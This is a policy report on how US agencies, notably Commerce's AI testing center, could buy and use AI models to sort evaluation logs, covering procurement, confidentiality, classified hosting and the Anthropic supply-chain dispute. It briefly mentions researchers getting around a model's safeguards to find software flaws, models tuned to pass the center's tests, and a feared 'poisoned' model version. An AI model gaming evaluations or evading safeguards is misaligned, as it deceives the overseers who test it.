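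OMB's memo *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) excludes AI embedded in a common commercial product, such as a word processor. An analyst who opens a log in a word processor with a built-in AI assistant may therefore lack protections that she would have in a dedicated AI service, although the CUI rule still applies. GSA has proposed a contract clause that, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, defines government data to include everything the government submits to a model and everything the model generates in reply. The clause was still a proposal on July 20 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

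Isolated hosting goes further than either promise, because the model runs in a separate environment that its developer's staff cannot enter. An agency can get this by using one company's model through another company's cloud. But the cloud company may also be an overseen firm. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* lists an IL5 authorization, so Google already hosts sensitive government data. If the testing center used Claude on Google Cloud to read OpenAI's logs, Anthropic could not access the text, but it would be on Google's machines.

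Secure enclaves may be an answer to that as well. An enclave is a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to look into. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, from the nonprofit OpenMined, describes running Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside enclaves on Google's cloud. The testers were the auditing group AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute. They could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses. The same arrangement could let Gemini read OpenAI's logs without Google seeing them.

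But the pilot used a small model and sets of test prompts, which is much less demanding than an agent working through thousands of files. Its users also had to trust the enclave's hardware on a cloud that Google owns. An earlier trial between Anthropic and Britain's AISI in 2024 used only public materials, including the old model GPT-2. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced joint research on evaluations in which the data, model or test must stay confidential.

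The analyst could avoid showing a company's logs to its rivals by having each company's model read that company's own logs. OpenAI would then see nothing about a competitor, but it might see the center's tests and scoring notes and prepare its next model for them. A model might also judge other models from the same company leniently. For logs from an unreleased model, using a company's model therefore risks exposing either the developer's secrets to a rival or the center's tests to the developer. An openly downloadable model run on the government's own computers would avoid both risks, if one were good enough.

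Even a service with perfect confidentiality may refuse the work. A headline on OpenMined's site reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had to move off commercial AI services to read the logs of a July 2026 break-in by AI agents. A likely reason is the services' safeguards against hacking, which could also block the analyst's logs because they contain similar material.

### The unpublished agreements and staff rules

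A developer could settle much of this by stating in its testing agreement which tools may read its logs. Outsiders can't tell whether any developer has, because NIST announced the May agreements without publishing their text. It said only that they support information-sharing and testing in classified environments, and that evaluators from across government may take part. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson told reporters that the older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI now "reflect updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding).

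The voluntary framework for early access is no more open. In its *Complaint* (2026), the nonprofit Protect Democracy, suing under the Freedom of Information Act, alleges that the framework is unclassified but that the White House has declined to disclose its contents or participants. The suit asks for the framework's text, participants and terms, but not the classified benchmarks. Its defendants include Commerce's export-control bureau but not NIST, so even a successful suit may not reveal the testing center's own agreements with developers.

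Commerce also has not published its AI policy alongside the strategy that describes it, and neither Commerce nor NIST appears to have published a rule on which data staff may enter into generative AI. PYMNTS's *US Patent Office Bans In-House GenAI Use* reported in 2024 that the Patent and Trademark Office, a Commerce bureau, barred its staff from using programs like ChatGPT or Claude for work outside a test environment. Staff could still use some approved AI tools, including those in the office's patent database. The ban predates the department's move to USAi.gov, and the testing center's staff may work under different rules.

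Other departments have been more open. The Department of the Interior (2026) lets staff use generative AI on sensitive data as long as the data stays inside an approved "trust boundary", a set of systems that controls who can access the data. Processing the data outside the boundary counts as a leak. The Department of Energy adds requirements for generative AI to its existing security and procurement processes. Interior's rule would help the analyst more because it specifies where the data may go, but it doesn't settle whether a boundary that contains a competitor's model protects a developer's secrets well enough.

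Commerce's testing center has some influence over the tools the department's staff use. In March 2026 it agreed to help GSA evaluate models for USAi.gov, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. GSA did not answer questions about whether it would publish the results.

### Models on classified networks

A classified network cannot use a model hosted on the public internet, so someone must install a copy inside. Under DISA's rules, Secret information may go only into clouds reserved for the Defense Department or the federal government, and these must stand alone or connect only to Secret networks. The cloud company first obtains a provisional authorization from the department. The office that wants the service then obtains its own ATO and a connection approval, and names a certified team to defend the system. Each new version of the model must also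 be installed inside, so models on these networks are likely to lag behind the commercial ones.

On May 1, 2026, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the War Department, announced agreements to put AI on both its IL6 and IL7 networks. The eight companies listed in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Anthropic was not included after its dispute with the administration, although Claude had already been running on classified networks inside a product from the contractor Palantir. An agreement did not mean that a company's tool was ready to use. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were on contract and others were still settling details, and the department gave no dates or prices. Two months later, Senator Warren's office pressed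 the department in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) on how much Congress and the public knew about its use of the tools.

Four of the eight, counting SpaceX for xAI, are also companies whose models Commerce's testing center examines. But a copy on a classified network is about as isolated as a commercial model can be, since the developer's ordinary staff and systems cannot reach it. Under the CUI rule, safeguards approved for classified information are also sufficient for CUI, so an analyst with access could lawfully have such a model read unclassified company logs too. That would solve most of the problem of exposing a company's secrets to a rival, but the work would have to move into a secure room.

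Whether the center's staff have such access is not public. The eight agreements cover the Defense Department's networks, so a Commerce analyst would need access from that department or from another agency with a suitable system. NIST has announced that its own agreements support classified testing, but the announcement concerns the models being tested and does not mention AI tools for the testers.

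She would also need a security clearance, which follows a background investigation, and a reason to see the particular information. A Top Secret investigation commonly takes many months, so one that starts when a developer hands over a new model will finish long after the 30-day review ends. The number of cleared staff is therefore effectively fixed for any given evaluation. The most sensitive intelligence also requires a specially built room, where people leave their phones and laptops outside. Anything the model writes there, even a table of scores, stays in the classified system until someone has reviewed it for release.

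This makes staff time scarcer. In the earlier example, an analyst could cover only 2,000 logs a month because of the time spent checking flagged logs, so a hypothetical team of five could cover 10,000. If only two held clearances, the team could cover at most 4,000 classified logs a month, and fewer after those two spent time moving files in and reviewing results before moving them out. A better model would help only if it raised fewer false alarms. NIST has not said how many of the center's testers hold clearances. No team was hiring in September, so the center could add cleared testers only by getting clearances for people it already had.

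## How do agencies buy AI, and on what terms?

The analyst has no authority to buy an AI service, even if it has every clearance her logs require. In the federal government, only a contracting officer, an official who holds a written warrant, can commit an agency to more than a small purchase. If the analyst accepts a vendor's terms herself and runs up a bill, the agency does not have to pay unless an authorized official later approves the deal.

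### The ordinary route

A purchase starts with a requirement, a written statement of what the team needs. The team sends it to the contracting office, and a budget official certifies that the money is available. The contracting officer then looks for a contract vehicle, an existing agreement under which agencies can place orders. If one fits, the officer issues an order and the vendor opens the accounts. If none does, the officer has to run a new competition.

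Agencies usually buy commercial software through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, from vendors that GSA has already approved. GSA has negotiated terms and ceiling prices with these vendors, so an agency normally compares a few quotes and places an order. Sales through the schedule passed $51.5 billion in fiscal 2024, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Plans Refresh of Major GWACs by End of January*. GSA added ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the schedule in August 2025.

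An employee with a government charge card can buy without seeking competing quotes below the micro-purchase limit, which has been $15,000 for most purchases since October 2025. The employee may not split a larger need into smaller purchases to stay under the limit.

"Other transaction" agreements are exempt from most procurement regulations. Congress has authorized only certain agencies to use them, mainly for research and prototypes. They suit tools that no vendor sells yet. In June 2025, the Defense Department used one worth up to $200 million to have OpenAI build prototypes.

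The times below are rough and leave out the security and data reviews.

| Route | Best use | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Charge card, under the micro-purchase limit | A small trial | Days |
| Order under the Multiple Award Schedule | Seats or tokens from a listed vendor | Two weeks to two months |
| Other transaction agreement | A prototype | Two to four months when it goes well |
| New competed contract | A large or unusual need | Six months to more than a year |

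Only a card purchase can be completed comfortably within a 30-day early-access window. For anything larger, the agency needs an order in place before the developer hands over the model.

### OneGov and USAi

GSA launched OneGov in April 2025 to negotiate with technology companies for the whole government. Patrick Newbold, chief information officer of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, argued in FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* (2026) that one buyer with the whole government's buying power should get a better deal than 50 agencies negotiating separately for similar services. In the AI deals that began in 2025, several developers charged $1 or less per agency.

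GSA's *Buy SI* (short for "super intelligence") listed these prices on November 25, 2026.

| Offer | Price | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | March 31, 2027 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens | December 2028 |
| Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 |
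| USAi | Platform fee plus the cost of use | None listed |

The first three are flat prices for chat seats, each of which is one person's account. A person who types questions and reads the answers can use only so many tokens in a day, but an agent can run all night, so a flat price with no cap on use would expose the vendor to very large bills. Vendors therefore add limits. The original ChatGPT deal included unlimited use of advanced models for only 60 days, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2026). The Grok deal included higher usage limits and versions aligned with FedRAMP only with an upgrade (GSA, 2025), so the analyst's department may not be able to authorize the 42-cent version for her logs.

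Metered deals have no such cap. Anthropic's deal sets no minimum purchase and covers both its chat products and the API, which AI agents need, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. OpenAI dropped its usual fee of $15 per user per month, FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reported. Under that deal, agencies pay only for the tokens they use, at half price. Anthropic's product was still in the pipeline for FedRAMP's newer path in November, but a separate version, Claude for Government, had reached general release on September 30 with the older High authorization.

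Agencies get smaller discounts on software that organizes agents into workflows than on chat. MeriTalk's *GSA Inks OneGov Deal With CORAS for Agentic AI Capabilities* reports that CORAS, which sells an agent platform, is offering 80% off its reporting and analytics product but 40% off the one that carries out workflows, until September 30, 2027. Another vendor, named US AI, offers up to 30% off software for building and running agents, and two-week trials for $1.

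USAi, the government's own platform, lets staff compare models from several companies. MeriTalk describes it as a shared environment for evaluation and experiment, in contrast to platforms where agencies build and run their own agents. The analyst could use it to test which model reads her logs best. Running an agent over thousands of logs each month is closer to production work, and her office would still need money for the tokens because USAi passes on the cost of use.

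### What the rules demand of a seller

OMB has issued three memos that apply to these purchases, and GSA has added a contract clause of its own.

| Rule | Main demands on the seller | What it could keep out |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 (April 2025) | Information for a risk assessment, if the use is "high-impact" | A high-impact tool whose risks the agency cannot reduce |
| M-25-22 (April 2025) | No training on nonpublic data without consent; portable data; clear pricing; access for independent tests | Services without an ATO; foreign models, by preference |
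| M-26-04 (December 2025) | Usage policy, model documentation, user guides and a channel for complaints | Sellers that cannot get documents from the developer or refuse to correct violations |
| GSA clause (September 2026) | Limits on where data goes; a record of agents' steps; notice of incidents and changes | Tools that send data to uncleared services; some models under foreign control |

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, mostly directs agencies to remove barriers to AI use. Its strictest requirements apply only to high-impact AI, whose output is the principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, civil rights, public safety or critical infrastructure. An agent that sorts logs for a person to check probably falls outside that definition, but a model might meet it if its summary were the main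 basis for deciding whether a new release was dangerous.

M-25-22 covers contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025. It limits vendors' use of data, requires an authorization to operate (ATO) before deployment, and directs agencies to test what they buy on data the vendor cannot see. It also sets a policy of buying American-made AI as far as possible, but does not ban foreign AI.

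OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI". Models that agencies buy must be truthful and ideologically neutral. At a minimum, the vendor must provide the four items in the table, most of which large developers already publish. Agencies can ask for more, including details of bias tests, safety filters and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. They should make the requirements material terms of the contract, so that they can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

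A small firm that builds a transcript reader on someone else's model has a harder time supplying the documents because, as OMB acknowledges, what a reseller can supply depends on the developer's cooperation. The burden also varies by department. OMB wanted agencies to have new procedures in place by March 11, 2026. DOE (2026) issued its instructions to Energy Department buyers in May, and the Pentagon's standard contract language did not come out until October. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that the Pentagon language gives vendors 15 business days to answer a notice about a suspect output.

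Overseers' research may not exempt them from these rules. M-25-21 and M-25-22 exempt most AI for research, but M-26-04 does not. All three exempt work on tests and standards for general use. Some of the analyst's work might qualify, since her center publishes evaluation methods, but a report on one company's model probably would not. Under a footnote in M-25-22, the memo does not cover an AI product that an agency is examining for violations of the law, but it does cover the same product when the agency uses it to examine someone else. By that reasoning, the rules would apply to a model the analyst uses in her work even if they did not apply to it as the subject of her tests.

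The Federation of American Scientists has found that agencies and vendors have trouble navigating the AI guidance added to ordinary procurement rules, especially on when to assess risks. A cautious contracting officer who cannot tell whether an exemption applies has good reason to ask for all the documents.

GSA's clause took the longest to settle. The first draft, in early 2026, banned AI components made or controlled outside the United States. It also barred models from refusing requests because of their vendors' policies, which could have excluded any developer that insists on usage limits. GSA dropped both provisions in June, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) and *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Dropping the refusal rule keeps more models on sale, but a vendor's safeguards may still block the analyst's logs,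 so she should read the usage policy before her office places an order.

GSA issued the final clause on September 28 as a "class deviation", a departure from its acquisition regulation that works as policy without formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19 for new GSA solicitations. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that schedule contracts will receive it through periodic updates. Until those updates are complete, two vendors on the same schedule may have different terms. A formal rule, with public comment, is due later.

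The clause applies when an AI model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes into it or comes out of it. It overrides the vendor's standard commercial terms. Vendors may not train on government data unless the contract expressly allows it, and they must report security incidents within 72 hours. Vendors of AI agents must also give the agency a summary, through an API, of the steps the agent recorded, which would help the analyst check the agent's work. The clause's definition of model output excludes logs and metadata, so a vendor's usage records may be less protected than the model's answers.

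*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had objected that the June draft could exclude open-source AI. The final version partly addresses their objection. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that contractors need not apply the foreign-control requirements to a model whose developer publishes its architecture, weights, code and data. The exception does not cover models whose developers publish only the weights, which affects a contractor selling a service built on, say, a Chinese open-weight model. If the testing center downloaded the same model onto its own computers without buying anything, GSA's clause would not apply, although M-26-04 still calls for agencies to check free models before using them.

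Resellers carry a risk they may not be able to manage. GSA's price list directs buyers of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to a reseller. The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that a contractor can be responsible for meeting the clause's requirements even when it doesn't control the model. The government may also suspend use of a model at any time. A reseller could respond by charging more or declining to carry specialist products with few buyers.

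### One team, two purchases

Suppose the analyst's team has 20 people and wants chat accounts for general work. Gemini for Government costs 47 cents for the whole agency, however many people use it. Someone higher up in the department would place the order, or may already have done so, and the team would ask for accounts. Ordinary seat fees would not be a serious obstacle either, since 20 seats at OpenAI's usual $15 a month would cost $3,600 a year before tokens, far below the micro-purchase limit. The discount matters more to a department of 40,000 people, which would pay $7.2 million a year in seat fees at the same rate.

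Suppose the team wants coding agents to sort evaluation logs, at metered prices. The contracting officer will ask how much the team expects to spend, and the team doesn't know because it has never done the work this way. Say it guesses that 17 people will use $100 of tokens a month at list price and three will use $2,000. The total is $7,700 a month, or $3,850 after a 50% discount, which comes to $46,200 for the year. That is too much for a charge card, and splitting it into quarterly purchases to stay under the card's limit would be illegal. The team needs an order backed by certified funds.

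If two of the light users then find the agents useful and become heavy users, the discounted bill rises to $5,750 a month, and $46,200 lasts about eight months. The agents then stop until the budget office certifies more money and the contracting officer changes the order, even if a developer has just delivered a new model. Forrester analyst Tracy Woo says in FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that a few power users can account for most of the cost, so successful adoption creates a budgeting problem. GSA advises buyers to set usage limits, which keep the spending legal but also stop work the agents were doing well.

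| Step | Chat seats | Metered agents |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 20 accounts | Estimated tokens for untried work |
| Funds | Less than a dollar until February | $46,200, with a real chance of running out |
| Vehicle | OneGov offer | OneGov offer through the schedule |
| Security | One service to authorize | The service, the machine that runs the agent's code, and each connected tool |
| After the order | Renewal in February | Monthly monitoring, and a new approval if use grows |

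The schedule handles both purchases, but the second gets stuck first on the estimate and then on the tools the agent connects to. GSA's clause generally confines government data to agreed premises or FedRAMP-authorized services unless the contracting officer consents in writing. If the agent needs to send her logs to an uncleared debugging service, she must get that consent or do without the service.

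A short trial would help with the estimate. If the team's first guess is right, $15,000 on a charge card would buy nearly four months of tokens, enough to measure actual use before deciding how much to order. The trial would still need an ATO. It also has to be a real trial, because a team that already knows it wants a year's supply is not allowed to split the order into smaller purchases.

### When the cheap offers end

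The near-free offers made buying easier. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, covering about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). That is roughly 28,000 people per order, so large organizations were evidently buying for their whole workforce. A GSA official said in FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* that some agencies used the deals as a basis for negotiating their own contracts.

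GSA's savings claim is weaker evidence. In September it credited the AI deals with saving about $1.4 billion across some 3.5 million employees, or about $400 each. The government saved that much only if it would otherwise have bought accounts for all those people at much higher prices.

Agencies had little time to consider alternatives when the offers ended. GSA announced the new ChatGPT terms on September 10, 20 days before the old ones expired. Anthropic extended its offer by a month, and the replacement arrived on October 27, four days before the extension ended. Google's deadline moved from September 30 to November 15 and then to February 2027. An agency that wanted to change vendors would have needed a schedule order, which commonly takes weeks, as well as new accounts, training and an ATO. Few could have done that in time, so most had little choice but to stay with their vendor or lose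 the service.

Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, predicted something like this in a March paper. According to FedScoop, she argued that a nominal price makes a deal look low-risk, while the real costs come later, once staff depend on the tool and the agency has lost its bargaining power. M-25-22's advice on avoiding dependence on one vendor likewise favors sellers that don't use bulk pricing or exclusive discounts.

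So far her prediction has come only partly true. Neither new agreement requires a minimum purchase, rival models are available through the same schedule, and a 40% or 50% discount is much better than a return to list price. Habit is harder to measure. In late October the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it intended to buy Claude models without competition, according to a Nextgov report cited in The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). That could be lock-in or a judgment that Claude suits the department best. Staff who lose a familiar tool may also turn to unapproved ones. In a Thomson Reuters survey, 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools their organization had not approved.

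The offers gave agencies a year to learn what AI was worth to them before paying full price, and Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, expected vendors to base their renewal prices on that year's usage. But the analyst's team could not work out from a year of chat records how many tokens an agent needs to go through the team's logs. An overseer also has a particular reason to avoid depending on a vendor, because it may examine that company. Switching vendors in the middle of an evaluation would mean rewriting prompts and checking that the new model catches what the old one caught.

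## What happens when the government bars a supplier?

A government order can force an agency to change vendors abruptly. In February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and some had cut off access by that evening. The Defense Department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier on security grounds. Congress created that power mainly to keep out saboteurs, but the department used it against an American company over contract terms.

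### Two limits on military use

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that the Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's usage policy for defense customers was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations. It still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons pick and attack targets without a human decision.

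In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the department switch vendors if it disagreed.

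Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the law already limits the military and that no vendor should also have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time when they needed an exception. A military would understandably reject that arrangement, whatever it thought of the two limits.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

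### The February order and the March injunction

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump posted his order on social media, allowing a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War". About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

Civilian agencies acted before the six months were up. GSA suspended Claude on USAi the same day and dropped Anthropic from its Schedule. On February 28 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees nuclear power plants, turned down a request to authorize a Claude model. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models. Several Commerce Department offices removed the company's products in early March.

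Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which had to be challenged in different courts. On March 26, Lin blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's measures under the first statute, and GSA restored Claude. Anyone who used Claude through USAi had therefore gone without it for at least 27 days. The injunction returned agencies to their position before the order, but they could still stop buying Claude for ordinary reasons.

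The other designation stayed in force because the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) declined to suspend it on April 8, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court was unwilling to override the Defense Department's choice of AI suppliers during a war. After that, civilian agencies could use Claude while the Defense Department was removing it.

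### Why two courts disagreed

*Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a note to contractors from the law firm Mayer Brown, explains how the two laws work. The laws' definitions are similar but differ in a few words that decided most of the litigation.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense law passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
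| Who may use it | The defense secretary and the heads of the military services | The head of any executive agency |
| What it covers | Technology for national security systems | Information technology generally, including cloud services |
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
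| Outcome | Lin struck the designation down on August 27 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2 to 1, on September 25 |

Lin read section 3252 as a law about covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She also found the government's evidence thin. It was mainly a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that it cannot access a model once the department has deployed it. The government then cited the risk that the company might "poison" a later version. Lin answered that many technology vendors could do the same. The department had also skipped required steps, including explaining to Congress what milder measures it had considered. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's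 ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile intent but concluded that "manipulate" in section 4713 does not require a bad motive. According to the National Law Review's summary of the opinion, the test is what a supplier does to a product's function, and training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. The majority also let the department make a "clean break" instead of reviewing its uses of Claude system by system. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words beside it, such as "sabotage", because otherwise the government could designate any contractor that enforces terms officials dislike.

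The courts also disagreed about motive, which the wording does not explain. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the government had acted because of the contract dispute. Lin relied partly on an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The email is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. But it is consistent with a contract dispute, and under the majority's reading of section 4713, a dispute over the model's limits was sufficient grounds.

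The majority's reading could affect any AI developer, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. If a hacking safeguard stopped a model from reading the analyst's logs, an agency head could in principle treat the safeguard as manipulation and exclude the company. The National Law Review adds that a software provider able to cut off a customer for not paying might also qualify. Any agency head can use Section 4713, including the commerce secretary.

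The Defense Department took much longer than the civilian agencies to stop using Claude. Its technology office allowed 180 days for removal, and the department kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. In October a spokesperson told MeriTalk that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". But when Michael was asked on CNBC on November 20 whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he replied "Not for sort of war activities", which leaves open some other use. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the interview.

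On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample.

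In California, the government appealed the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled. The National Law Review reported in October that nothing further had happened there after the permanent injunction. Departments also differ in how they view the company. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", and Michael responded that the designation still stood, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

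### The June export-control order

In June the Commerce Department used a different legal route, an export control order, that led Anthropic to turn off two Claude models. On June 9 Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure companies, and Fable 5, a version "made safe for general use", to the public. According to Harris and Cho, the department required Anthropic on June 12 to keep both models from any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic probably had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals, and it turned both models off for everyone (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*).

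The department was concerned about misuse. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them use it to find software flaws, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Zimmermann (2026) reported in *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* that late in the month Lutnick let some companies and agencies use Mythos again. The department lifted the order on June 30. Fable 5 then became available to everyone again, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to US organizations that the government had approved.

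Unlike the February order, which targeted government users of Claude, the June order targeted foreigners, and American officials lost the models as a side effect. The loss lasted 18 days, more than half of the new 30-day review window. It did less damage than the February order because customers could fall back on older Claude models and keep most of their prompts. But if an analyst in the department that issued the order had moved her work to Fable 5 in its first three days, she would have had to move it back without warning.

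### Testing Mythos and using it

On April 14 Politico reported that federal agencies were quietly sidestepping Trump's ban, and that Commerce's testing center was "actively testing" how well Anthropic's newest model, Mythos Preview, could hack. Reuters could not confirm the report in its own story, which CNA carried as *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model*, and neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department immediately commented. The report is plausible because the center had a testing agreement with Anthropic and exists to examine models like Mythos.

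"Sidestepping" was probably the wrong word by then. Lin had blocked the ban 19 days earlier, and the designation still in force applied to the Defense Department's purchases, so the center needed no exception. If the ban had survived, its effect on testing would have been unclear, because Trump ordered agencies to cease "all use" of Anthropic's technology without defining "use". GSA was removing a product from a staff platform, which would not necessarily affect an evaluation. The nuclear security agency's instruction was broader, covering any funded work in which a Claude model "is being used". That could include research on Claude as well as research done with its help.

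Testing was also easier to arrange, because the center gets models under agreements with their developers and needs neither a Schedule contract nor a place on USAi. Staff who wanted to use Mythos for their own work needed more than a testing agreement. On April 16 Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) described talks between the White House and Anthropic about deploying the model in government. Eight weeks later agencies were still waiting for usage guidance, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026). Lin's order, however, cites news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. In April, an evaluator at the center may therefore have been allowed to test how well Mythos finds software flaws but not to use it to sort the test logs.

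It is not public whether the center's staff used Claude for their own work before February, so the direct loss to AI overseers could be anywhere from nothing to several weeks of work. There is firmer evidence from regulators in other fields. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to authorize Claude, and a contractor that had been spending millions of dollars a year with Anthropic switched to a rival's model for its work on a Food and Drug Administration contract.

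The Pentagon's exclusion can still affect a civilian agency through a contractor. The standard clause bars firms from using a designated product in performing an affected federal contract and requires them to report any such use within three business days. Commercial work is exempt. But the National Law Review notes that it is unclear whether the clause covers a shared accounting system or a tool with Claude built into it, so some firms may remove Anthropic's products entirely. For example, a company that builds transcript software for both the Pentagon and the testing center may find it cheaper to maintain one version without Claude than two separate versions. The center would then lose Claude even though no one at Commerce had decided to drop it.

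### What a team loses

Suppose that in January 2026 the analyst had built her log-sorting agent on Claude, through USAi. Trump posted at 3:47 p.m. on a Friday, and GSA suspended the models that day. On Monday she would still have her logs, code and instructions to the model, but she had refined the instructions to correct Claude's mistakes, and another model would make different ones. She would no longer know how many false alarms to expect. She also could not safely compare February's results with March's, because a change in the rate of suspected cheating might come from the new log-sorting model rather than the models being tested.

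Using several suppliers does not fully solve this, because barring one can still change the results. Suppose the center's three reviewing models rate one transcript 9, 5 and 2 for suspected cheating. The average is 5.3, just over the threshold of 5, so the center reports it. If the government bars the company behind the first model, the average falls to 3.5 and the center doesn't report it. If the government instead bars the company behind the third, the average rises to 7.

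In February, agencies could not have kept using Claude by buying it through another company's cloud, because the order covered the technology no matter who sold it. State Department staff received instructions to remove Anthropic even as a subcontractor.

A team can prepare for losing a supplier by running a second company's model on a sample of its logs all year and keeping a set of transcripts that people have already judged. If the team loses access to the first model, it can test the second against that set in days and adjust its threshold. For the team whose agents cost $3,850 a month, running a second model at similar prices on one log in ten would add about $385 a month. The administrative burden is larger, because the second model needs the same permissions as the first before anyone knows whether the team will have to switch to it.

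The backup also has to remain available after the same decision. On June 26, while Anthropic's two newest models were under the export order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request. For those few days, a team that relied on both companies' latest models could have lost access to all of them. Older models from both companies remained available, as did any open model the team had already installed on its own machines.

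## How do annual budgets decide when money can be spent on AI?

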